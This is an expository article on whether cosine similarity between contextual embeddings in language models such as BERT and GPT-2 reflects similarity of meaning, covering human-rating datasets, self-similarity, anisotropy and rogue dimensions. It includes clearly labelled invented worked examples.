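# Does cosine similarity between contextual embeddings track similarity of meaning?

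## What is being compared, and what would count as tracking meaning?

A language model estimates which words are likely to appear at a given point in a text. To do this, it turns each word into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, which it computes anew for each context. Researchers call this vector a contextual embedding. They often compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, a score based on the angle between them, and take a high score to mean that the two words or sentences are close in meaning. Whether this is justified depends on how the model produces the vectors and on how strictly we define "tracks meaning".

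### From a text to a vector

Older methods such as word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) produce static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. The Stanford lecture slides *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* use the word "bank" to show how contextual embeddings differ. A static embedding of "bank" is the same whether the word refers to a riverbank or a place to withdraw cash, while a contextual model produces a different vector for each use.

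Much of the early evidence on contextual embeddings comes from two models, Google's BERT (2018) and OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). Both first split text into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments. Each token gets a starting vector, which each layer of the model then revises by mixing in information from other tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer, and "contextual embedding" usually means one of these hidden states. BERT comes in two sizes, one with 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, the other with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers. Even in the smaller one, a ten-token sentence yields 120 hidden states to choose from.

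BERT computes a token's vector using context on both sides of the token, while GPT-2 uses only the context before it. In "the bank was muddy", the word "muddy" therefore does not affect GPT-2's vector for "bank" at any layer.

Getting a single vector for a word requires several more decisions. If the tokenizer splits the word, researchers usually average the vectors of the pieces. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018), in *WiC*, did this when they tested BERT. About 22% of their test pairs contained a target word outside the model's vocabulary. Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, points out that some tokenizers treat "cat" with and without a preceding space as different tokens, which start from different vectors.

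Many human ratings are of isolated words, while the models normally process running text. One can give the model the bare word, or put it in a short prompt such as "meaning: dog", as Ranjan did. Another method, which takes more work, is to collect many sentences containing the word and average its vectors across them. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Word Similarity*, used sentences from English Wikipedia and also averaged BERT's last four layers. Averaging across sentences gives a steadier vector but blends the word's senses, so the vector for "bank" falls somewhere between the riverside and the financial institution.

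Comparing whole sentences requires pooling, which reduces many token vectors to one. The simplest method is to average all the token vectors. BERT also places a special token at the start of every input, and that token's hidden state can represent the sentence. With GPT-2 and similar models, people often use the last token's vector, since only that position has access to the entire text. Two papers that both report "the cosine in BERT" may therefore have compared different kinds of vectors.

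### The cosine

For two vectors u and v with n coordinates each,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the dot product, u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ². Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The Stanford slides give an example that counts how often three words occur near "large", "data" and "computer". "Apricot" has the counts (2, 0, 0), "digital" (0, 1, 2) and "information" (1, 6, 1). The dot product of "digital" and "information" is 0 + 6 + 2 = 8, and their lengths are √5 and √38, so their cosine is 8 / (√5 × √38), or about 0.58. The cosine for "apricot" and "information" is 2 / (2 × √38), or about 0.16. By this measure, "information" is closer to "digital" than to "apricot", as one would expect from their meanings.

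Cosine similarity ignores vector length. Suppose the corpus contained ten times as much about apricots, and the first vector became (20, 0, 0). Its dot product with "information" would rise from 2 to 20, past the 8 for "digital", but the cosine would stay at 0.16. People adopted cosine because it removes the advantage of larger counts, which has little to do with meaning. In document retrieval, where the vector space model goes back to Gerard Salton's work around 1971, a vector records how often each word occurs in a document, so longer documents have larger counts. In vectors that count the words appearing near a given word, frequent words have larger counts.

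Researchers kept using cosine when they moved from count vectors to static embeddings. *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) compared several kinds of word vector with human ratings, and computed every model's score as a cosine. Researchers then applied cosine to contextual embeddings, though the original argument for it does not automatically carry over. Because a hidden state is not a table of counts, its length may reflect more than frequency, and its direction may not hold everything relevant to meaning. The case for cosine is stronger for models with contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and usually has the cosine in its objective.

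The cosine is also symmetric, meaning cos(u, v) always equals cos(v, u), but human judgements of similarity are not. Zhou and colleagues give the example that people find a cat more similar to an animal than an animal to a cat. No single cosine can reproduce both judgements. Most test sets collect only one rating per pair, so the mismatch doesn't show up in them.

### Similar or merely related

Semantic similarity is likeness of meaning, while relatedness is broader and includes any strong connection. A car and a bike are similar because both have wheels and carry people. A car and petrol are closely related because they occur together in the world and in sentences, but they are not alike. Similarity and relatedness overlap heavily, and Hill and colleagues found it hard to think of similar pairs that were not also associated, except for a common word and its rare synonym, such as "camel"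 and "dromedary".

Many word pairs are associated but not similar in meaning. Hill and colleagues took pairs from a free-association experiment, in which people wrote down the first related word that came to mind, and scored each pair by its closeness in WordNet, a lexical database that arranges word senses in a hierarchy. More than a tenth of the associated pairs scored below 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, including "refrigerator" and "food".

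The distinction matters here because language models learn from the contexts in which words occur. "Coffee" and "cup" often appear together. A high cosine similarity between them may accurately reflect that association but overstate how similar their meanings are.

### The human judgements

Three datasets of isolated word pairs recur in this literature, and they measure different things. SimLex-999 contains 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs. Hill and colleagues recruited 500 native English speakers, showed them that "cup" and "mug" are synonyms while "car" and "tyre" are only related, and had them rate similarity on a slider from 0 to 6. The published scores run from 0 to 10.

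The older WordSim-353 measures relatedness, despite its name. *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection* (Gabrilovich, 2002) reports that 13 people rated 153 of its pairs and 16 rated the other 200, from 0 for totally unrelated to 10 for very much related. The instructions told raters to count opposites as similar. Ratings in WordSim-353 and SimLex-999 can differ widely. According to the Cambridge Computer Laboratory, which hosts SimLex-999, "coast" and "shore" get about 9 in both, but "clothes" and "closet" get 8.00 in WordSim-353 and 1.96 in SimLex-999. Much of the difference comes from the wording of the task. When Hill and colleagues had 100 new participants rate the WordSim-353 pairs under the SimLex-999 instructions, the mean rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07.

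The MEN collection, associated with *Multimodal Distributional Semantics* (Bruni, Tran and Baroni, 2014), has 3,000 word pairs and also concerns relatedness. Crowd workers chose the more related of two pairs instead of giving each pair an absolute score. A pair's score is the number of times it was chosen in 50 such comparisons. MEN's vocabulary leans towards concrete things because the words came from a bank of images.

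None of these sets tests the new feature of contextual embeddings, which is that a word's vector changes with the sentence. The Stanford Contextual Word Similarity set (SCWS) was an early attempt to test this. Ten crowd workers rated each of its 2,003 word pairs, with each word shown in a passage. But Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados found that only 8% of the pairs compare a word with itself. In the rest, the two words differ, so a static embedding that ignores the passages can still do well.

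Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados built WiC (Word-in-Context) to close that gap. Each item gives two sentences containing the same noun or verb, and the task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. The "bed" of a river and the bed someone sleeps in count as different meanings, while a "window" of time for catching thieves and a two-hour window of clear weather count as the same. A static embedding gives the word the same vector in both sentences, so it can do no better than chance. The labels come from dictionary resources, chiefly WordNet, whose sense distinctions are notoriously fine, so Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados removed pairs of closely related senses. People working without a dictionary matched 80% of the remaining labels, but only 57% on a sample of the removed items, which is barely above chance.

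A same-or-different label thus depends partly on the dictionary. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) built a new fine-grained test set from WordNet and prompted large language models with its questions, without using cosine similarity. Annotators then reviewed 140 answers that the labels marked as wrong, and agreed with the model on 76 of them. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a sports club is the same kind of "club" as a committee that takes decisions, so a vector that separates the two uses is not obviously mistaken.

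For sentences, the usual standard is Semantic Textual Similarity (STS), a shared competition that began with *SemEval-2012 Task 6* (Agirre, Cer and colleagues, 2012). Annotators grade each pair of sentences from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (completely equivalent). Shared words are not enough for a high score. In an example reprinted in *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017), a sentence about birds flying out of the nest and one about birds flying into it score only 2. Cer and colleagues also distinguish similarity from relatedness, since "night" and "day" are highly related but not particularly similar.

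### Scoring against people, and people against each other

To compare cosines with ratings, researchers mostly use the Spearman correlation, written ρ. They rank the pairs by human rating, rank them again by cosine, and measure how well the two orders agree. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. A value of 1 means identical order, 0 no monotone trend, −1 complete reversal. The STS competitions officially used the Pearson correlation, which measures how close the scores come to lying on a straight line, so figures of the two kinds should not be set side by side.

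People disagree in their ratings too, so agreement between them gives a rough yardstick for how high ρ could reasonably go. There are two common ways to compute it. For SimLex-999, two individual raters correlate at 0.67 on average, while one rater correlates with the average of all the others at 0.78. For WordSim-353, the corresponding figures are 0.61 and 0.756. Hill and colleagues cite a 2012 model that scored 0.713 on WordSim-353, which is above human agreement by the first measure but below it by the second.

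Neither figure is a strict ceiling. The target is an average over many raters, which cancels individual quirks, so a model can come closer to it than any one person does. But beating individual raters may mean little. On SCWS, individual raters agree with each other at 0.35, and one rater agrees with the rest at 0.52. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados got 0.65 from word2vec, which ignores the passages around the words, although SCWS was built to test whether models use them.

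### Three claims

"Cosine tracks meaning" can stand for at least three claims, and evidence for one is often presented as if it supported the others.

The claim that cosine similarity tracks meaning can be read in three ways. The weakest is a ranking claim, that within one setup cosine orders pairs by similarity roughly as people do. A stronger one is a common-scale claim, that a given value, say 0.7, indicates the same degree of similarity across words, layers and models. The third is a diagnostic claim, that a high cosine implies shared meaning and a low one implies its absence.

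Here are some invented scores for six word pairs at two layers of an imaginary model.

| Pair | Human rating (0–10) | Cosine, layer A | Cosine, layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa / couch | 9.5 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| lake / pond | 8.0 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| car / bus | 6.0 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| coffee / cup | 2.5 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| judge / court | 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| violin / gravel | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.88 |

Both layers put the pairs in the same order. Compared with the human order, "lake / pond" is two places too low, and "car / bus" and "coffee / cup" are each one place too high. The squared differences sum to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/210, or about 0.83, and the ranking claim holds. On a real dataset, 0.83 would be an excellent result, higher than the 0.78 correlation between a typical SimLex rater and the other raters.

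The common-scale claim fails across layers. The best synonyms have a cosine of 0.34 at layer A, while two unrelated words have a cosine of 0.88 at layer B. The claim also fails within a single layer. At layer A, the cosines for "lake / pond" and "coffee / cup" differ by only 0.02, although people rate their similarity at 8.0 and 2.5.

The diagnostic claim fails in both directions, because "violin / gravel" has a high cosine at layer B and "sofa / couch" has a low one at layer A. Giving each layer its own cut-off would help with the unrelated pairs, but at either layer any cut-off low enough to include "lake / pond" also includes "coffee / cup".

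Spearman's ρ cannot detect any of this, because it depends only on order. If all the cosines were compressed into the range from 0.88 to 0.97 without changing their order, ρ would stay the same. Testing the common-scale claim requires other measurements, such as the average cosine between randomly chosen tokens at each layer, which is one measure of anisotropy. Testing the diagnostic claim requires labelled cases and a threshold. For WiC, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados tuned a threshold on one set of items and applied it to another.

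Different uses of cosine similarity depend on different claims. A search engine that sorts documents by their cosine with a query needs little more than a good ranking. Interpreting a chart of average cosines across a model's layers as a history of how meaning develops assumes that the layers share a common scale. Deleting one of any two sentences that score above 0.9, on the grounds that they are duplicates, relies on the diagnostic claim.

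## How similar is a word to itself in different contexts?

If cosine similarity tracks meaning, a contextual model's vectors for "dog" in different sentences should be close together when the word has the same sense. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how close a word's vectors are across contexts.

The experiment covered the 12-layer BERT, the 12-layer GPT-2 and ELMo (2018), an older recurrent model that processes text word by word in each direction. The text came from the STS competitions of 2012 to 2016, in which many words appear in more than one sentence. For example, "dog" appears in one sentence about a panda dog running on a road and another about a dog trying to get bacon off his back. Ethayarajh kept words that appeared in at least five different contexts and took their vectors from every layer, including the input layer, where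 the model has not yet added any context.

### Self-similarity and its baseline

Let x₁, …, xₙ be a word's vectors in n contexts, all from the same layer. The word's self-similarity is the average cosine over all pairs:

SelfSim(w) = (1 / (n² − n)) Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ cos(xⱼ, xₖ)

If three occurrences of a word have pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its self-similarity is 0.7. A value of 1 means that the word's vector points in the same direction in every context.

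The number means little by itself. Suppose a word has a self-similarity of 0.95. If random words in that layer average 0, context has hardly moved the word. If random words average 0.99, the word's own occurrences are less alike than two unrelated words usually are, and context has moved it a great deal. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted a baseline b, the average cosine between randomly sampled words from different contexts, and estimated it separately for each layer from 1,000 sampled vectors:

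SelfSim*(w) = SelfSim(w) − b

The baseline also measures anisotropy, the tendency of vectors to point in roughly the same direction, and it was high. Researchers often describe this geometry as a narrow cone. In GPT-2 the baseline was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then climbed steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. BERT and ELMo also tended to have higher baselines in higher layers, although BERT's second-to-last layer was well above its last. Only ELMo's input layer had an average near zero. Because the baseline varies so much, raw cosines have no common scale. A score of 0.6 is ordinary for two unrelated words in GPT-2's middle layers but would be strikingly low in its last.

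After the subtraction, self-similarity fell with depth in all three models. It was lowest in GPT-2, where it was close to zero in the last layer. On average, the vectors for two occurrences of the same word were still more alike than those for two different words. Ethayarajh concluded that upper layers produce more context-specific vectors.

### Is subtraction a sound correction?

Subtraction corrects only part of the distortion, as a simple model shows. Suppose that every vector in a layer is the sum of a shared vector m and a part of its own, that the own parts all have the same length, and that they lie at right angles to m. If m accounts for a fraction b of each vector's squared length, then

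cos(x, y) = b + (1 − b)c

where c is the cosine between the own parts of x and y. For random words c averages 0, so the baseline equals b. Subtracting it leaves (1 − b)c, and one must also divide by 1 − b to get c back. With c fixed at 0.5, the scores look like this:

| Baseline b | Raw cosine | After subtracting b | After also dividing by 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
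| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.50 |

Adjusted self-similarity, which subtracts the baseline b, can never exceed 1 − b. In GPT-2 that maximum is about 0.4 in layers 2 to 8 and almost zero in the last layer, so the last layer's score had to be near zero however stable the words' vectors were. Part of the reported fall with depth is therefore due to the falling maximum.

For BERT, there is independent evidence that the fall is real. In *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021) plotted self-similarity without subtracting a baseline, and it still declined through most of BERT's layers, with a peak in layer 11. Where the raw score falls and the baseline rises, c, the difference between them, must fall too.

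A more direct remedy is to subtract the layer's average vector from every vector before computing any cosines. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) does this for models trained on program code. Centring can change which pairs rank highest, which subtracting a constant from all the scores in a layer cannot do. In practice the ranking may change little. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, computed a score from each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine, and centring changed it by an average of 0.003 across 21 models. Neither correction fully removes the effect of the few coordinates that can dominate a cosine.

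### Words in the same sentence

Context could make vectors more specific simply by pulling all the words of a sentence together. To check for this, Ethayarajh defined intra-sentence similarity, the average cosine between each word's vector and the mean vector s̄ of its sentence:

IntraSim(s) = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(s̄, xᵢ), where s̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ

With the random-word baseline subtracted, words in the same sentence grew more alike in ELMo's higher layers. In BERT's higher layers they mostly became less alike, but stayed more alike than random words. In GPT-2 the adjusted similarity was close to zero in most layers and highest in the input layer.

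The baseline does not quite fit this measure because it compares two separate words, while intra-sentence similarity compares a word with an average that already includes it. Ten vectors at right angles to one another have pairwise cosines of 0, yet each has a cosine of √(1/10), or about 0.32, with their mean. If ten vectors of equal length all have pairwise cosines of 0.6, each has a cosine of 0.80 with their mean, which is 0.20 higher whether or not the words share a sentence. ELMo and BERT had adjusted scores above 0.20 in all but one layer, but some or all of each score may come from including the word in the average. This effect generally shrinks as the baseline rises, which could explain part of BERT's decline but not ELMo's increase.

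### How much of a word lies along one direction

The third measure, maximum explainable variance, asks how well a single fixed vector could stand in for all of a word's contextual ones. Put the word's vectors side by side in a matrix and compute its singular values σ₁, σ₂, and so on, from largest to smallest. Each σᵢ² is the amount of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions, and the first direction captures as much as any single direction can. Then

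MEV(w) = σ₁² / Σᵢ σᵢ²

Ethayarajh measured how much of the variance in a word's vectors a single direction could explain, then subtracted the same figure for a random assortment of words. The result was less than 5%, on average, in every layer of every model. Before the subtraction, the figure was also below 5% in ELMo and BERT, but around 30% in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2. Ethayarajh concluded that static embeddings would be a poor replacement for contextual ones, and that the models do not simply pick one of a finite number of sense vectors for each word. A summary on the Stanford AI Lab blog gives the example of "mouse", which on this view does not have one vector for the rodent and another for the device.

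These percentages are hard to reconcile with the formula. For vectors of equal length, MEV can't be smaller than their average cosine, because the direction of their mean accounts for at least that share of the variance. Random words in GPT-2's middle layers have an average cosine of 0.6, and occurrences of the same word are closer than that, so the unadjusted MEV should be above 60%, about double what the paper reports. A likely explanation is that the calculation first subtracted each word's mean vector, as principal component analysis normally does.

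If so, the 5% describes how a word's variation is spread across directions and doesn't measure how large the variation is. A word whose vectors all lay very close to their mean could still score 5%, and its mean would be an excellent static replacement. The conclusion about senses is better supported, because two tight clusters for "mouse" would put most of the variation along the line between them and give a high score. A low score is still compatible with loose, overlapping clusters.

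### Does a low score mean a change of meaning?

The words with the lowest self-similarity across ELMo's layers were "and", "of", "'s", "the" and "to". Stopwords (very common function words) had some of the lowest self-similarity in all three models. Since these words have few senses, Ethayarajh inferred that a word's vectors vary because it appears in varied contexts, not because it has many senses.

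The stopwords show that a word with few senses can still have embeddings that vary greatly, but not that senses matter little for other words. The paper also has no separate measure of how varied a word's contexts are. Garí Soler and Apidianaki tested the role of senses more directly, using sentences in which annotators had labelled each word with its WordNet sense. They compared 418 single-sense English words with 418 multi-sense ones, using ten sentences for each. In BERT, the single-sense words had higher self-similarity at every layer. Among multi-sense words, self-similarity fell as the number of senses rose. Frequent words tend to have more senses, so they repeated the comparison with word groups balanced for frequency, and again with groups balanced for part of speech. The differences shrank, but the order stayed the same.

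But one of their results supports Ethayarajh's view. Multi-sense words had lower self-similarity than single-sense words even when all ten sentences used the same sense. Garí Soler and Apidianaki suggest that such words appeared in more varied contexts in BERT's training data, and that this still affects their vectors. More senses and more varied contexts both seem to lower self-similarity, and we can't tell from a low score which is responsible.

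Another explanation is the training task. GPT-2 learns to predict the next token, and it uses its last-layer vector for "the" to predict the token that follows. Likely continuations include "cat" and "baby" after "she fed the", and "law" and "tax" after "they repealed the". So the two vectors for "the" have to differ, even though the word means the same in both phrases.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained models with the same design and data on different tasks, then estimated how much information each layer's vectors carry about the input token. In models that predict the next word, this information decreased steadily with depth while information about the next word accumulated. In models trained like BERT, which fill in hidden words, it decreased at first and recovered in the top two layers. A model trained to translate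 lost much less of it. GPT-2 predicts the next word, so one would expect self-similarity to fall towards its top layers even if no word ever changed its meaning.

Garí Soler and Apidianaki link BERT's layer-11 peak to the recovery that Voita and colleagues observed. But Ethayarajh found a high baseline similarity between random words at the same layer, which could also produce a peak in the raw scores. The two explanations have not been separated.

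A word's position also affects its self-similarity. BERT and GPT-2 add a position signal to each token's starting vector, so the same word has different vectors as the second and ninth words of a sentence, even before the first layer. Low self-similarity therefore shows that context has changed a word's vector, but the change may not concern meaning. High self-similarity, measured against the baseline, is reasonable evidence that context has changed the vector little.

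### Anisotropy in newer models

Studies of newer models have mostly measured the cosine between random vectors rather than self-similarity. Holmström and colleagues examined models from five families, including Qwen3 and SmolLM3, which, like GPT-2, predict the next token. They drew 5,000 random pairs of vectors per layer from text in ten languages. At the layer where the languages overlapped most, the average cosine ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* reports average cosines of 0.74, 0.84 and 0.94 for three code models, each at the layer where that model's average was lowest.

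Other models have much lower values. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares the final-token vectors of different prompts, leaving out the last layer, and finds averages of about 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model and about 0.8 for a Pythia model. These figures aren't comparable with Holmström's, which come from tokens throughout the text. But Llama and Pythia were measured in the same setup, and the gap between them shows that a baseline measured on one model can't be used for another.

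The pattern across layers varies too. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, sampled random words in two Llama-family models and found that the average cosine jumps in the second layer, drops back, stays fairly level and rises again towards the end. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, found that anisotropy peaks in the middle layers of next-token models but is flatter across layers in models like BERT. Instead of average cosine, they measured the share of variance along the strongest direction after subtracting the mean vector. Subtracting the mean removes the shared direction that causes a high average cosine, so their middle-layer peak does not contradict GPT-2's rise at the end. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reviews later work that links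 the middle-layer peak to a few extremely large activations.

*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) relays the objection that average cosine doesn't measure anisotropy, because isotropy properly means variance spread evenly over all dimensions, which IsoScore captures and average cosine does not. For example, a perfectly round cloud of vectors far from the origin has a high average cosine even though its variance is evenly spread, while vectors split equally between two opposite directions average about 0 even though they all lie on one line. The average for random words is still the relevant comparison when interpreting a cosine, because it shows what score unrelated words get.

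A model with a high average cosine similarity can still perform well. Holmström and colleagues found that Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were among the most anisotropic models they tested and did best at transferring skills learned in English to other languages.

### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

BERT, GPT-2 and nearly all later language models are transformers. Their layers rely on self-attention, in which each token's vector takes in a weighted mix of other tokens' vectors. Ethayarajh suspected that anisotropy was inherent to making vectors contextual, or at least a by-product of it. Another explanation is that training keeps pushing the vectors of rare tokens in the same direction, which shifts the whole set over time.

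In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) argued that rare words can't fully explain anisotropy. All the models they tested that build their vectors from characters or bytes had clearly anisotropic layers, although such models should largely avoid anisotropy if rare words were the cause. Most transformers for speech and images, which have no vocabulary of words, also had clearly anisotropic layers, while most image models without self-attention were close to isotropic.

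Godey and colleagues then looked for a mechanism. Self-attention computes a query vector and a key vector for each token, and the dot products between queries and keys determine the attention weights between tokens. When they added the same vector to all the inputs of an untrained transformer layer, its attention became more concentrated on particular tokens. In saved checkpoints of a BERT model, the average query and average key drifted along a common line during training, in the same or opposite directions, as attention sharpened. They propose that training favours sharp attention and that a shared drift comes with it.

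The evidence suggests that transformers have a strong tendency towards anisotropy, with exceptions. One of their image transformers, MiT, was roughly isotropic, and the paper's earlier version, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), claimed only that anisotropy "may be" inherent to self-attention. In response, Machina and Mercer (2024) found that the larger Pythia language models produce isotropic final vectors, which they attributed to the models' last normalisation step. The 0.8 for Pythia in the 2026 comparison is compatible with this, since that comparison left out the last layer.

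Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, tracked the input vectors of tokens during training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens moved less than rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance from the token's average position. In EuroBERT, whose makers balanced its training data across languages, the correlation was weak or absent. Self-attention may push vectors toward a shared direction, uneven word frequencies may strengthen this effect, and a final normalisation step may cancel it. That would fit all of these results, but none of the experiments varied the three factors together.

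## Why can a few coordinates decide the score?

A contextual embedding has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and one would expect a similarity score to draw on most of them. In many language models it draws mainly on a handful. The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

If a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, their terms make up most of this sum. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) calls such coordinates rogue dimensions. They typically have averages far from zero and vary much more than other coordinates.

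### What one large coordinate does

Two vectors of length 1 at right angles have a cosine of 0. Giving each an extra coordinate with the value 3 raises their dot product from 0 to 9 and each length from 1 to √10, so the cosine becomes 9/10. The same change raises a cosine of 0.8 to 0.98. For any two vectors of length 1, it turns a cosine of c into (c + 9)/10, which squeezes the range from −1 to 1 into the range from 0.8 to 1 but doesn't change how pairs rank by cosine. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025), a paper on image models, proves the general result that two vectors converge in direction as a shared coordinate grows, whatever their other coordinates are.

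The ranking of word pairs can change when the large coordinate varies between tokens. Suppose the original vectors have length 1, and "lake" has a cosine of 0.8 with "pond" and 0 with "judge". We then add a coordinate that is 3 for a word that opens its sentence and 1 for any other word. If "lake" and "judge" open their sentences and "pond" does not, the cosine of "lake" and "pond" becomes 3.8/√20, or 0.85, while that of "lake" and "judge" becomes 0.90. "Lake" now scores closer to "judge" than to "pond" because of the words' positions in their sentences.

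A coordinate with a large average therefore raises all the cosines, and one with a large variance scrambles their order. A coordinate that averages zero but varies widely could scramble the order while leaving the average cosine near zero, so a low average cosine does not rule out the problem.

### Measurements in four models

Timkey and van Schijndel looked for rogue dimensions in the 12-layer versions of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained BERT) and XLNet (which learns to predict words in shuffled orders). They fed the models 128-token passages from English Wikipedia and drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens. They then averaged each coordinate's term in the cosine over all pairs. These averages add up to the average cosine, so dividing each one by that total gives the coordinate's share. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each one's share would be about 0.001.

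They also removed the coordinate with the largest share, recomputed the cosines, and squared the correlation between the new and original cosines. The result is the fraction of the variation in the original scores that the remaining coordinates can explain.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share of the top coordinate | Share of the top three | Variance explained without the top coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
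| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 0.275 | 0.809 | 0.967 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 0.763 | 0.972 | 0.819 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 0.884 | 0.889 | 0.046 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 0.663 | 0.945 | 0.566 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.124 |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 0.031 | 0.077 | 0.998 |

In GPT-2's last layer, three coordinates account for about 97% of the average cosine similarity. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

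The last column matters more for ranking. In BERT's layer 11, the cosines over the remaining 767 coordinates explain less than 5% of the variance of the originals. Most of what distinguished a high-scoring pair from a low-scoring one was a single number in each vector. GPT-2 needs a larger cut: without one coordinate the last layer still keeps 82% of the variance, but without three it keeps only 23%. (The paper prints identical figures for removing three and five coordinates in every layer of all four transformers, so one of those columns is probably a slip.)

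After Timkey and van Schijndel removed five coordinates, the average cosine between random tokens was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. Occurrences of the same word were then clearly more alike than random tokens in all of these layers, including GPT-2's last, where Ethayarajh had found an adjusted self-similarity close to zero.

The average of 0.885 for that layer is also well below the cosine of almost 1 that Ethayarajh reported for the same model. Nobody has traced the gap to one cause, but Ethayarajh used a smaller sample, shorter texts and an early version of the software library. Because the rogue coordinates in GPT-2's last layer vary so much, the average depends on which tokens are sampled and their positions in the text. One version of the library may also have returned the vectors before GPT-2's final normalisation step, which rescales every coordinate, and the other after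 it.

Pooling can also raise cosine similarity, because averaging the token embeddings in a sentence tends to cancel what is particular to each word and keep what they all share. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, found an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between random sentences in GPT-2.

### Position, punctuation and the model's predictions

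Real models show a pattern close to the invented example with "lake" and "judge". Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the values of the highest-variance coordinate in each layer and found separate clusters for the first token of the input and for full stops. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of first tokens had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with about 0.6 for tokens in other positions. In GPT-2, shared context cannot explain this similarity, because the model computes a first token's vector without using any other token.

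They then tested whether these coordinates affect the models' predictions as much as they affect the cosine. They set one coordinate to zero in one of the last four layers and measured the change in the model's predicted probabilities with KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate the cosine barely changed the predictions. The mismatch between the coordinates' effect on the cosine and their effect on the predictions was smaller in BERT.

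A very large coordinate in the last-layer vector can have almost no effect on the model's predictions. The model scores each candidate token by taking the dot product of this vector with a stored vector for that token. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so a coordinate that adds roughly the same amount to every score barely changes them.

### Four repairs

Timkey and van Schijndel tried four ways to limit the influence of rogue dimensions:

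- Mean subtraction centres each coordinate on zero.
- Standardisation centres each coordinate and then divides it by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates vary equally.
- Removal of top principal components centres the vectors and then deletes the directions along which they vary most, here seven of them.
- Rank correlation replaces each coordinate's value with its rank within the vector and correlates the ranks of the two vectors.

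Subtracting the mean may not be enough, as the three-word example shows. Suppose the extra coordinate is 1 for half of all tokens and 3 for the other half, so its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. Suppose the other 767 coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√767, or about 0.036.

| | lake / pond | lake / judge |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra coordinate | 0.80 | 0.00 |
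| Extra coordinate 3 for all words | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Extra coordinate 3 for "lake" and "judge", 1 for "pond" | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| The same, after mean subtraction | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| The same, after standardisation | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Mean subtraction turns the values 3 and 1 into 1 and −1, which are still far larger in magnitude than anything else in the vectors, and the order stays wrong. Standardisation gives the extra coordinate the same weight as each of the other 767. Ranking the values within each vector has a similar effect, because the largest coordinate can contribute at most about 0.004 to the rank correlation of two 768-number vectors, however large it is.

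Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences, then compared the cosines between these averages with human ratings from four sets of word pairs. Standardisation worked best, improving on the raw cosine everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Mean subtraction helped in most layers but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue coordinates have exceptionally high variance.

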